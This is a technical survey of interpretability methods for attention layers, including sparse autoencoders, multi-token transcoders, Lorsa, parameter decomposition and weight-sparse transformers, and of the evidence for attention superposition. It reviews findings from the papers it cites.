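An attention-output SAE finds features in what the heads of a layer produce together. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers joined the heads' outputs into one long vector, just before the multiplication by $W_O$, and trained an SAE to reconstruct it. A feature's direction $d$ then has one slice for each head, $d = [d_1, d_2, \dots]$. The share of the feature that belongs to head $h$ is

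$$\frac{\lVert d_h \rVert}{\sum_m \lVert d_m \rVert}.$$

If a feature's slices for two heads have lengths 3 and 1 and its other slices are zero, the two heads' shares of the feature are 75% and 25%. A feature can therefore span several heads. The survey of GPT-2 small's polysemantic heads used these shares to choose which features to examine for each head.

The SAEs for GPT-2 small's 12 layers averaged 3 to 21 active features at a time. When the researchers replaced a layer's output with its SAE reconstruction, they avoided 76% to 99% of the damage caused by zeroing that output. Zeroing is a severe baseline, which makes these scores look better. They judged about 80% of the features they sampled to be interpretable. In the one layer of Gemma-2B they tested, the SAE had 90 active features at a time, its reconstruction avoided 75% of the damage, and 66% of its features were interpretable.

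#### Two induction heads that looked redundant

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5. Researchers had wondered why models have so many heads that seem to do the same thing. The features with the largest shares in L5H1 were mostly active when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in "ABC … AB". This suggested that L5H1 specializes in long matches and L5H5 in short ones.

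The researchers then tested this without the SAE and found that both heads are induction heads, but L5H1 relies more on long matches. On sequences of random tokens, when only one token matched, L5H5 put an average of about 0.7 of its attention on the token that induction predicts, while L5H1 put less than 0.3 there. L5H1's share rose above 0.7 with longer matches. In real text with long matches, the researchers replaced one token so that only a single token still matched. L5H1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still gave it 0.43.

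#### What the position signal in IOI depends on

The SAE features also clarified the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit uses the position of the repeated name, but they didn't know how the model represents that position. Three features in layer 5 that matter to the circuit distinguish a repeated name that first appeared before "and" from one that first appeared after it.

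To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. One alteration changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions of "John", which changed their absolute positions and the distance between them but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. So the signal depends heavily on the word "and", a dependence that is hard to see from the attention patterns or from ablating heads.

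Attention-output SAEs explain what a layer writes, given where its heads attended. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added them to attribution graphs. The graphs then showed the layer and token position where attention moved information, but they found this less useful than they had expected because the new features were often similar to ones already in the graph or easy to guess from them.

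### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multi-token transcoders, because these learn what information to move and how to move it at the same time. Feature $k$ has an activation $z_{k,j}$ at each source token $j$, much as in an SAE. The transcoder moves this activation to later tokens using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns:

$$P^k_{ij} = \sum_h \lambda_{k,h}\, A^h_{ij}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} P^k_{ij}\, z_{k,j}.$$

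Here $d_k$ is the direction the feature writes, and the weights $\lambda_{k,h}$ are fixed after training. The weights can be negative, so a feature can represent the two-head example above with weights of 1 and −1. Jermyn and colleagues call these weights the feature's head loading vector. Kamath and colleagues' head loadings are different because they describe one edge on one prompt.

A researcher can examine such a feature at both the source and destination positions, whereas an attention-output SAE feature has activations only at the destination. However, training requires whole passages of text instead of single token positions.

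Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on a layer of an 18-layer model. Many features had attention patterns that were easy to describe. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Features that carried out induction relied mainly on known induction heads, and often several of them had nearly identical head loadings. Another common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it. The researchers didn't know its purpose but suggested it might detect changes from one token to the next.

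#### Tying each feature to one head

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called these results a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

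The restricted version is a special case of the ordinary one, so we should expect it to do at least slightly worse even if every function belongs to one head. But a factor of two to four is large. If heads were the natural units, restricting each feature to one head should make little difference.

In a related experiment, Jermyn and colleagues tested whether they could learn features first and then work out how heads move them. They trained an SAE on the residual stream and used a single-head transcoder to move its features. This did somewhat better than an ordinary single-head transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high. In other cases it did about as well or much worse, and its features were much harder to interpret. This suggests that what a model moves and where it moves it are connected, so a method that learns only what is moved may split attention into the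 wrong units.

#### One layer or two

Attention functions might also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of both layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads, and compared it with a pair of SAEs trained on one layer each. The joint SAE used about half as many active features as the pair at the same error, and its normalized error was about 0.3 lower with the same number of active features.

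They regard this as significant evidence of cross-layer attention representations. But a joint dictionary would need exactly half as many features if every feature in one layer had a partner in the other that was always active with it. Value vectors from both layers come from the residual stream at the same token, and much of the information in that stream persists between layers, so heads could have matching values without working together. The result is a good reason to train dictionaries on several layers, but weaker evidence that one attention function is incomplete without heads from both layers.

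### Trying to learn where heads attend

Multi-token transcoders inherit their attention patterns. To explain the patterns themselves, Jermyn and colleagues tried a method called QK diagonalization. It trains one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature that has the same number. In the simplest version, each feature has a single activation, and the score is

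$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_k \alpha_k(q_i)\, \beta_k(k_j),$$

where $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ are the activations of the $k$-th query and key features. With a hundred features on each side, this leaves 100 possible pairs instead of 10,000. Jermyn and colleagues call these rank-1 QK features. The training compares the attention pattern after softmax with the head's real pattern.

An ordinary head already computes its score as a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ products, so the features are useful only if far fewer than $d_{\text{head}}$ of them are active. Jermyn and colleagues had trouble getting the normalized error down to about 0.25 under that condition. In almost every version, all but about a thousand induction features were inactive or contributed almost nothing. When they trained on several heads together without restricting the signs of the head weights, about half of the remaining features raised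 the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled.

Adding more features didn't help. This could have been a training problem, but the researchers suspected that a reasonable number of rank-1 features can't reproduce a head's attention, so they moved on to features that match several directions at once. The induction features they found were often more interesting than literal copying. For example, one matched surnames, and another matched syllables in words that begin with C or K.

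Anthropic's later work on QK attribution drops the one-to-one pairing.

### Lorsa

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns new attention patterns. Each Lorsa unit $u$ reads one value direction $w_u$ and writes along one output direction $o_u$:

$$z^u_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^{g(u)}_{ij}\, w_u^\top x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{u \in \text{top } K} z^u_i\, o_u.$$

At each token, the layer keeps only the $K$ units with the highest activations. A unit's activation is exactly the sum of one term per source token, so researchers can see which earlier tokens produced it.

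The attention pattern $A^{g(u)}$ belongs to a group of units that share one QK circuit. He and colleagues wanted QK circuits with few dimensions, but performance dropped sharply when they used fewer than the original head had. They kept the full dimension and shared each circuit to save parameters:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
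| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |

A group of Lorsa units is almost the same as an ordinary head whose output directions switch on and off separately. Performance fell when there were fewer QK circuits than original heads.

He and colleagues checked whether Lorsa only relearns the original attention patterns. When they trained new QK circuits from random weights, the replacement left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. When they fixed the QK circuits to those of the original heads, it left 12.4% unexplained. Lorsa therefore learns something that the original patterns don't provide, but the improvement is small. A researcher might accept the slightly worse fit to keep patterns that the model itself computes.

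#### What the units look like

Many Lorsa units are narrower versions of familiar heads. One in Pythia-160M performs induction only for "you". Its queries respond to words such as "with", "thank" and "do", and its keys respond to a "you" that came after the same word. Other units continue number sequences, complete abbreviations or attend to the first token of the text. The 2026 conference version by He and colleagues also describes "subtoken induction heads", which match characters rather than whole tokens.

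In Llama-3.1-8B, several units work together on arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three units move information about each number to the last token:

| Number | What the three units respond to |
|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43; a last digit of 4, 5 or 6; a last digit of 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 55 to 99; 38 to 63; a last digit of 2 |

Only 36 meets the first set of conditions, and only 62 meets the second. The units fetch the two numbers, so this doesn't explain how the model adds them. The description is also approximate. For example, the unit that responds to last digits of 4, 5 or 6 in this template responds mostly to 4 and 6 in ordinary text.

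To compare Lorsa with attention-output SAEs of the same size, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write descriptions of units in Pythia-160M and use them to predict when each unit would be active or where it would attend. In 24 comparisons across the layers, Lorsa did better in 6, the SAEs did better in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. So Lorsa's units are about as easy to describe as SAE features. This tests only whether people or models can predict the units' behaviour, and a unit could pass even if the original model computes the same output in another way.

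Most Lorsa units and most features in attention-output SAEs are never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) treats the structure of attention outputs as a problem for sparse dictionaries. Its method initializes each group of Lorsa units inside the subspace that one original head actively uses. Lorsa and attention-output SAEs also tend to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so switching between them may not recover what is missing.

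#### How many original heads a unit uses

For each Lorsa unit in Pythia-160M, He et al. estimated the smallest number of original heads that together account for more than 90% of its output. About half the units needed only one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and another eighth needed more. The main text of the 2025 version gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, but this breakdown, from the appendix, implies about half.

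Either figure would mean that many learned units don't fit inside one head. But Lorsa only has to match the sum of all the heads' outputs, so training doesn't discourage a unit from combining two heads with similar functions. Fewer units might also end up spread over several heads if each unit starts inside one head's subspace, as in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*.

### Replacing attention and MLPs together

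The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders to make complete replacement models. The graphs made from these models have one kind of node for attention and another for MLPs. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a website for studying learned features. Each attention layer has about 16,000 Lorsa units, of which 64 are active at a time.

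According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the graphs also show which features made a unit attend from one token to another. For each small unit, they list the features that contributed most overall and the most important pairs of query and key features. Ordinary attribution graphs lack this information because they freeze attention patterns.

However, the QK circuit in such a graph is one that Lorsa learned, so the original model may never compute the score being explained. Kamath and colleagues, by contrast, explain scores from heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku actually has. The replacement can differ considerably from the original. For example, heads in Llama-3.1-8B share keys in groups of four, a design that Lorsa deliberately doesn't copy. An explanation from a complete replacement model therefore needs a further test on the original model, for instance by changing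 the query feature in Qwen's residual stream and checking whether Qwen's output changes as the graph predicts.

The announcement gives no figures for how closely the complete replacement follows Qwen3-1.7B. Single layers of Lorsa left about 11% of the variance unexplained in Pythia-160M, and errors can accumulate when every layer is replaced. He et al. have also had trouble tracing connections between Lorsa units. In early attempts on full-size models, they couldn't find units that affect other units' queries or keys, as a previous-token head affects an induction head's keys. They report more success with a toy transformer whose layers they replaced completely.

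### Whether anyone has found attention superposition

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they had found significant evidence of attention superposition and were more confident that it occurs across both heads and layers. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected it occurs but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Jermyn, Luger and Batson are authors of both papers, so this isn't simply a dispute between two groups.

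The two statements rest on different kinds of evidence. Jermyn and colleagues compared whole dictionaries and found that features did better when they could use several heads. Luger and colleagues want an example of a specific behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear from a few heads together. They don't count a group of heads that help the model break lines of text, because each head is interpretable by itself, even though the heads produce a complex behaviour together.

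A dictionary can be biased towards features that span heads even when there is no such hidden behaviour. Suppose two heads both carry out induction but with slightly different attention patterns. A multi-token transcoder can average the patterns and use one feature, while a dictionary that ties each feature to one head may need two. Lorsa's "you" unit fits this description, since it draws almost equally on L5H0 and L5H7, both of which carry out induction. Luger and colleagues could reasonably say that it isn't the example they are looking for, even though it spans two heads.

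He and colleagues also cite polysemantic heads and the many heads that researchers have failed to interpret. Neither is strong evidence, because a head can perform several functions without involving any other head, and a head can be hard to interpret because its one function is abstract. The evidence that features often draw on several heads is stronger. It supports using units that can span heads, but it doesn't settle whether those heads have functions that can't be found by studying each head separately.

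Luger and colleagues suggest looking for a function that appears only in the weak activations of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it is strongly active. Researchers who looked only at each head's strongest examples would miss it. Luger and colleagues also doubt that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, represent what happens in real heads. A confirmed example of such a function would give researchers something to reproduce in a toy model.

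### One behaviour split into many features

In attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, each feature writes along a single direction. Luger and colleagues object that such features split up behaviours that need many directions. An induction head can copy any token, so its OV circuit has to carry many kinds of content. A dictionary of single directions represents this copying with one feature for "you", another for "board", another for surnames and so on.

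*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports hundreds of features that each predict one token by induction. The researchers studied the "board" feature closely and found that almost all of its strong activations were real cases of "board" induction. In a million tokens, they found only 68 places where the pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. In those places "board" was clearly not the word to predict, often because the text gave a stronger reason to copy something else. The feature is excellent by the usual standards, but it covers only a tiny part of what an induction head does.

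The split can make two similar computations look different. If a model copies "you" on one prompt and "board" on another, graphs made of these features may have no induction node in common, even though the same heads copied both words by the same rule. The narrow features are better for identifying which word the model copied, but an analyst studying how copying works would have to group them back together.

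Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features in multi-token transcoders cluster together because they have similar head loadings, meaning that they mix the original heads in nearly the same way. Cluster sizes varied smoothly, although the researchers had expected a division between small clusters for simple rules that move one piece of information and large clusters for general copying. An SAE trained on two layers gave a similar result. There may be no single number of output directions that suits most attention functions.

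In Lorsa, units that share a QK circuit often have related functions, but in some groups He and colleagues saw no connection between the units' meanings. Researchers therefore can't assume that every group corresponds to a single behaviour.

An earlier design by Jermyn and colleagues would let training choose the size of each unit. They trained a replacement layer with many heads and penalized each head by

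$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_*\, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose every singular value is 1 and $\beta = 0.75$. Four unrelated rules, each matching one direction and writing one direction, cost $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$ in a single head but only 4 in four separate heads. The penalty therefore separates them.

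Now suppose a head copies any of four kinds of content whenever any of four matching conditions holds. Its penalty as a single head is also 8. Splitting it into one head for every combination would take 16 heads and raise the total penalty to 16. Splitting only its outputs, as Lorsa does, would take four heads and bring the total to about 11.3. Keeping the behaviour in one head therefore gives the lowest penalty of the three.

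The replacement layer was difficult to train. Jermyn and colleagues found some heads that followed specific rules and others that seemed to carry out induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They thought the approach could probably work and turned to simpler experiments.

Larger units would also be harder to interpret. A feature with one output direction has one activation at each token, so a researcher can rank the activations and look up the text where they occur, but a unit with dozens of directions can do something different at each token. Luger and colleagues suggest that many attention functions might need only two to six directions, and researchers have interpreted features in that range before. But they think some functions may need nearly as many directions as a whole head, and their answer-selection head could be one of these cases.

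## Computations that the weights spread across heads

Lorsa and multi-token transcoders can combine several heads in one unit, but they replace the model's own attention layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, instead splits up the model's own weights, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD decomposes the weights of all the heads in a layer together, so a single part can span several heads.

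### Splitting the weights into parts

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c w_c\, r_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each part takes the dot product of its input with a read direction $r_c$ and writes the result along $w_c$. A singular value decomposition has the same form, but its directions must be at right angles, and it can't have more parts than the matrix has dimensions. VPD has neither restriction, and looks for parts such that the model needs only a few on any token.

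A second network gives every part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. During training, the researchers multiply each part by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1 and penalize any change in the model's predictions. A part with importance 1 therefore stays unchanged, while a part with importance 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. Some of the $m_c$ are random, and an optimizer chooses others to change the predictions as much as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage parts that are important on many tokens.

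Testing damaging combinations also handles cancelling effects that can mislead other circuit searches. If two parts cancel each other out, VPD has to mark both as important, because removing only one changes the output.

The same requirement discourages VPD from replacing one general part with many narrow copies. If it did, the masks would sometimes leave several copies on at once, and the output would be too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed roughly constant, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra features. But a behaviour that needs many directions, such as copying any token, still needs many rank-one parts, which researchers have to group. Their grouping method compares the parts' importances only at the same token, so it could fail to connect the query and key parts of an induction head.

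Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. About 10,000 parts were in use, and the average token needed 205 of them. With all the parts but no remainder, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 originally. The loss rose to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.99 with the importances as masks. The original model had reached a loss of 2.99 after about 9% of its training, so the parts marked as important leave out much that matters for prediction.

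The decomposition is also only moderately robust. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. The researchers want it to be more robust, but not completely robust, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that play no real role.

### Scores as pairs of query and key parts

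Goodfire, the company that developed VPD, points out that the method treats attention weights like any others. Splitting the query and key matrices also splits the attention score. For a query part $a$ and a key part $b$, let $w_a^h$ and $w_b^h$ be the sections of their write directions that belong to head $h$. Leaving out the remainders and the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score is

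$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} \big(r_a^\top x_i\big)\, \Big[(w_a^h)^\top R_\tau\, w_b^h\Big]\, \big(r_b^\top x_j\big),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream after normalization.

The factors in round brackets measure how strongly the two parts respond to the destination and source tokens, and are the same for every head. The factor in square brackets shows how head $h$ combines the two parts at distance $\tau$. Scaling up a head's queries and scaling down its keys to compensate doesn't change this factor, but it does change how large a part's weights look in that head.

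In layer 1, the second of the four layers, 15 query parts and 48 key parts are in use, so each score has at most 720 terms, one for each pair of a query part and a key part. A QK attribution with a hundred active features at each position has 10,000 terms.

The rotary term $R_\tau$ lets two parts produce a preference for nearby tokens even if both respond equally to every token. Suppose both parts write to a single pair of coordinates that rotates by 30° per token, and the parts line up exactly when the source is one token back. If their interaction is 4 at that distance, it falls to about 3.5 at two tokens back, 2 at three and 0 at four, and then becomes negative. A real head combines many pairs of coordinates that rotate at different speeds, which allows other patterns.

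### Previous-token attention in several heads

L1H1 looks like a standard previous-token head, since it puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. But several other heads in the layer also put a substantial share of their attention on that token.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to query part 316 and key part 329. The query part is needed on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%, so together they act as a nearly constant bias toward certain distances. Both parts have their largest weights in L1H1, but their interaction also favours short distances in other heads.

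When the researchers removed query part 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference. Query part 316 also interacts with other key parts, so this test doesn't isolate the pair's effect. But subtracting only the pair's term from the scores on individual prompts also eliminated the attention to recent tokens. Ablating L1H1 would have left the other heads' attention to recent tokens in place, since heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs.

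These heads seem to move different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. For all the heads except L1H4, which is the least involved in this behaviour, the overlap was close to chance or slightly lower. The overlap between the heads' write subspaces was close to chance or slightly higher. The researchers describe these differences as weak. The computation may be spread across heads because a single head here can read at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, while five heads with different read subspaces could read up to 640.

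Whether this is one computation or five similar ones depends partly on how we define a computation. VPD's penalties increase with the number of parts, so if several heads need the same input on the same tokens, one part that spans them incurs a smaller penalty than a separate part for each head. A shared query part is evidence that the heads use the same signal, but not that any of them depends on the others. We could equally describe the result as five heads that prefer recent tokens and copy different things from them.

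The preference for recent tokens is visible in individual heads, so this also isn't the example of attention superposition that Luger and colleagues were looking for. Bushnaq and colleagues use that term only for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over, and they don't show that here.

### Syntax boundaries and "there is"

Query part 316 also interacts with key part 119, which the model needs on 16% of tokens, including punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, a few tokens back in L1H0 and L1H5 and much further back in L1H4. L1H1 takes part in this behaviour as well as in previous-token attention, so its usual label describes only some of what it does.

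A more selective behaviour involves query part 308, which responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts mainly with one key part for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". Together, the three parts detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is". The query part also responds strongly to the verb in "he is", but it usually doesn't matter there because neither key part is active. An analyst who looked only at the query part's activations would overestimate how often it matters.

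Most of this interaction happens in L1H3, with some in L1H5 and almost none elsewhere, so VPD doesn't spread every behaviour evenly over the layer. The detector is crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret this as a limitation of the model itself, perhaps because it is small or the layer comes so early.

### Small circuits that fail under partial removal

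Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs whose nodes are weight parts at particular tokens. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of parts that produced "her" with everything else removed, and found six. With only those six parts, the probability rose to 0.895.

The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they don't show how the full model prevents its other parts from producing a different one. In a stricter test, an optimizer could put back any amount of the other parts, and the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search for a set of parts that could withstand such combinations kept 150, and the probability then fell only to 0.443.

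Both graphs include a path that carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost" through the attention in layer 3. In the larger graph, the model needs this path's query and key parts on almost every token, so the path seems to be using ordinary attention to the previous token. The value and output parts carry the information about gender. A label such as "gender head" would therefore describe what the path moves on one prompt but not the general rule that determines where it attends.

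On the prompt "< u , v", where the model predicts ">", the previous-token and boundary pairs in layer 1 both carry information about "<" to "v". This information helps activate a query part in layer 2 that matches opening brackets, so the layers are linked partly through Q-composition. Removing the layer 1 attention output parts at "v" lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. This ablation is stronger evidence than the edges in these graphs, because the edges are gradient estimates, which saturated attention can distort.

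### When researchers know the correct computation

Nobody knows in advance how many computations an attention layer in a language model should contain. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, avoids this problem by training transformers on sequences generated by several hidden processes, or factors, that run in parallel.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) had used sequences of this kind in *Transformers learn factored representations*. Five processes each emitted a symbol at every step, and the model saw each combination of five symbols as one of 432 tokens. Nothing in the tokens revealed that there were five processes. A model could predict the next token by tracking all the joint possibilities, which would take 242 dimensions, or by tracking each process separately, which would take 10. The trained models used about 10 dimensions, with a separate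 subspace of the residual stream for each process, orthogonal to the others.

One might expect each process to have its own attention heads as well, but nothing in the task requires it. If $P_f$ projects onto the subspace for factor $f$, then the heads' combined contribution from source $j$ to destination $i$ is

$$\sum_h A^h_{ij}\, P_f W^h_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The correct update for a factor constrains this sum and leaves the individual terms free. For example, suppose factor A needs a contribution of 0.6 from a nearby token and 0.2 from a distant one, while factor B needs the reverse. Two heads can achieve this in at least two ways:

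| Arrangement | Head | Attention to nearby and distant token | Strength of writing to A | Strength of writing to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized | Head 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Specialized | Head 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | Head 1 | 1, 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mixed | Head 2 | 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two models' totals are identical. Ablating one head in the specialized model destroys one factor's update and leaves the other intact, whereas ablating either head in the mixed model damages both updates. Neither head's attention pattern in the mixed model matches the pattern required for A or B.

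In the trained transformers, some heads specialized in one factor, others contributed to several, and sometimes several heads worked together on one factor. The study introduces *effective subspace attention* to recover the correct computation in all three cases. It is a single number that combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits write into a factor's subspace. Because it measures the heads' joint contribution, it can match the predicted update even when the individual attention patterns look meaningless.

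Which arrangement appears depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the spectrum of the hidden process (the eigenvalues of its transition matrix). *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why the spectrum matters. It uses a process with three hidden states that moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ at every step. An earlier token's influence on the prediction is multiplied by $1 - 3x$, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix, for each step back. When $x$ was 0.15, the trained model's attention weights closely followed this decay, being multiplied by about 0.55 per step, and depended little on which tokens appeared.

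If $x$ is 0.4, the factor is −0.2, so the influence changes sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't reproduce the alternation if its values depend only on the token. Two heads can do it by writing with opposite signs, one covering the odd distances and the other the even ones. In such a case, the division between heads comes from the limits of softmax and is weak evidence of how many separate things the model tracks.

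Researchers need to specify a subspace before they can measure effective subspace attention. In these experiments, they can work out from the hidden processes what each subspace should represent. In a language model, they would first have to find the subspaces, for example with a dictionary of features, and any mistake in finding them would carry over into the attention measure. The measure also summarizes what the heads move together, so it doesn't explain the scores that produced the attention patterns.

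### Training models with readable channels

Researchers can also train a model so that its smallest parts are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by starting with dense weights and forcing more of them to zero as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also kept at most about a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point where a node reads or writes.

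In weight-sparse transformers, a circuit's nodes include individual MLP neurons and single channels (coordinates) of a head's query, key or value. Each edge is one nonzero weight. In GPT-2 small, which is dense, single query and key coordinates depend on an arbitrary choice of basis. Sparsity removes most of the freedom to choose a basis, because changing it would usually turn many zeros into nonzero weights.

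Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it well when every other node was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the rest of the network could not adequately replace them.

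In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects that the opening mark is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A head in a later layer uses the first signal in a key channel and the second in a value channel. Its query is constant at the last token, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Whole-head analysis could find this head, but it wouldn't separate the signal that attracts attention from the one the head copies.

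Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested. One head attends almost evenly to the whole context, and a value channel detects opening brackets, so the head's output is the average number of opening brackets per token. A later head reads this average through a query channel. If the average is high enough, the later head attends to the text and predicts two closing brackets. Otherwise it attends to a sink, a learned alternative that contributes nothing.

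This explanation predicts two ways to make the model close the wrong number of brackets, and both worked. A long nested list dilutes the average, so the model closes only one bracket. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list raise the average, so the model closes two. The dilution attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests they use a similar average.

These are favourable cases, since Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks they studied closely partly because the circuits looked simple. Even so, the description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. The clean attention circuits may not be due to sparse weights alone, because the models also used heads with only 16 dimensions,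 which the researchers thought made individual heads easier to interpret.

### What carries over to larger models

In a forum post about VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about, but the evidence so far comes from a much smaller model with 67M parameters. A later follow-up, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, uses the same model and decomposition. Models with dozens of heads per layer could spread computations across heads differently. In many of them, several heads also share one key matrix, so a key part would span those heads because of the architecture, whether or not they compute anything together.

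The experiments with known factors show that training can produce heads that aren't natural units, but they don't show how common such heads are in language models. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* provides some indirect evidence from larger transformers. It compared models trained from different random starting points and found that their heads varied, especially in the middle layers and in deeper models, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. We would expect this if training determined the heads' combined output more tightly than how the computation is divided among them. But the heads could also differ because the models learned somewhat different computations, and comparing representations doesn't distinguish these explanations.

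Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of leading models. Researchers also can't simply use individual weights as units in a dense model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained one at a time, but that this wasn't true of the dense models it tested, including Pythia-70M.

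Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect the two kinds of model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their residual streams before each attention and MLP layer. One channel in the sparse model distinguishes single from double quotation marks. On a double-quoted string, they changed this channel's value to the one it has for a single-quoted string. When they translated the change through the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

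The bridge shows that the dense model has a direction with the expected effect on its output, but it connects only the residual streams, so it doesn't establish that the dense model's heads use the same query, key and value channels as the sparse circuit. Testing that would require changing the inputs to particular heads in the dense model and checking whether their attention changes as the sparse circuit predicts.

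## Comparing units on the same task

Most of the studies so far tested one way of dividing attention on their own tasks, so their results are hard to compare. A few studies score several units on the same model and task. Most of these compare ways of dividing activations, such as whole vectors, single coordinates, subspaces and SAE features.

### Labelled variables against SAE features

The IOI task suits such a comparison because researchers already know roughly which variables GPT-2 small uses to solve it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, described each sentence by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, they then computed one vector for every value of each attribute. The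 vector for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation $a$ is then approximately

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{correct = Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated = John}} + u_{\text{correct name first}}.$$

This dictionary is supervised because people supply the labels, but having labels doesn't guarantee that it works well. If an activation doesn't linearly represent an attribute, that attribute's vectors shrink towards zero as the data grow. When the researchers instead labelled sentences by their first, second and third names, the dictionary approximated the model poorly.

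With three vectors each in the query and key, an attention score splits into nine products plus terms for the averages. In the name mover L10H0, most of the products were close to zero. The repeated name and the order of the names mattered, as Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit predicts. Unexpectedly, the correct name mattered too. The head's query contains that name and lowers attention to it, so L10H0 suppresses both names and uses their order to select one. The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 don't suppress the correct name.

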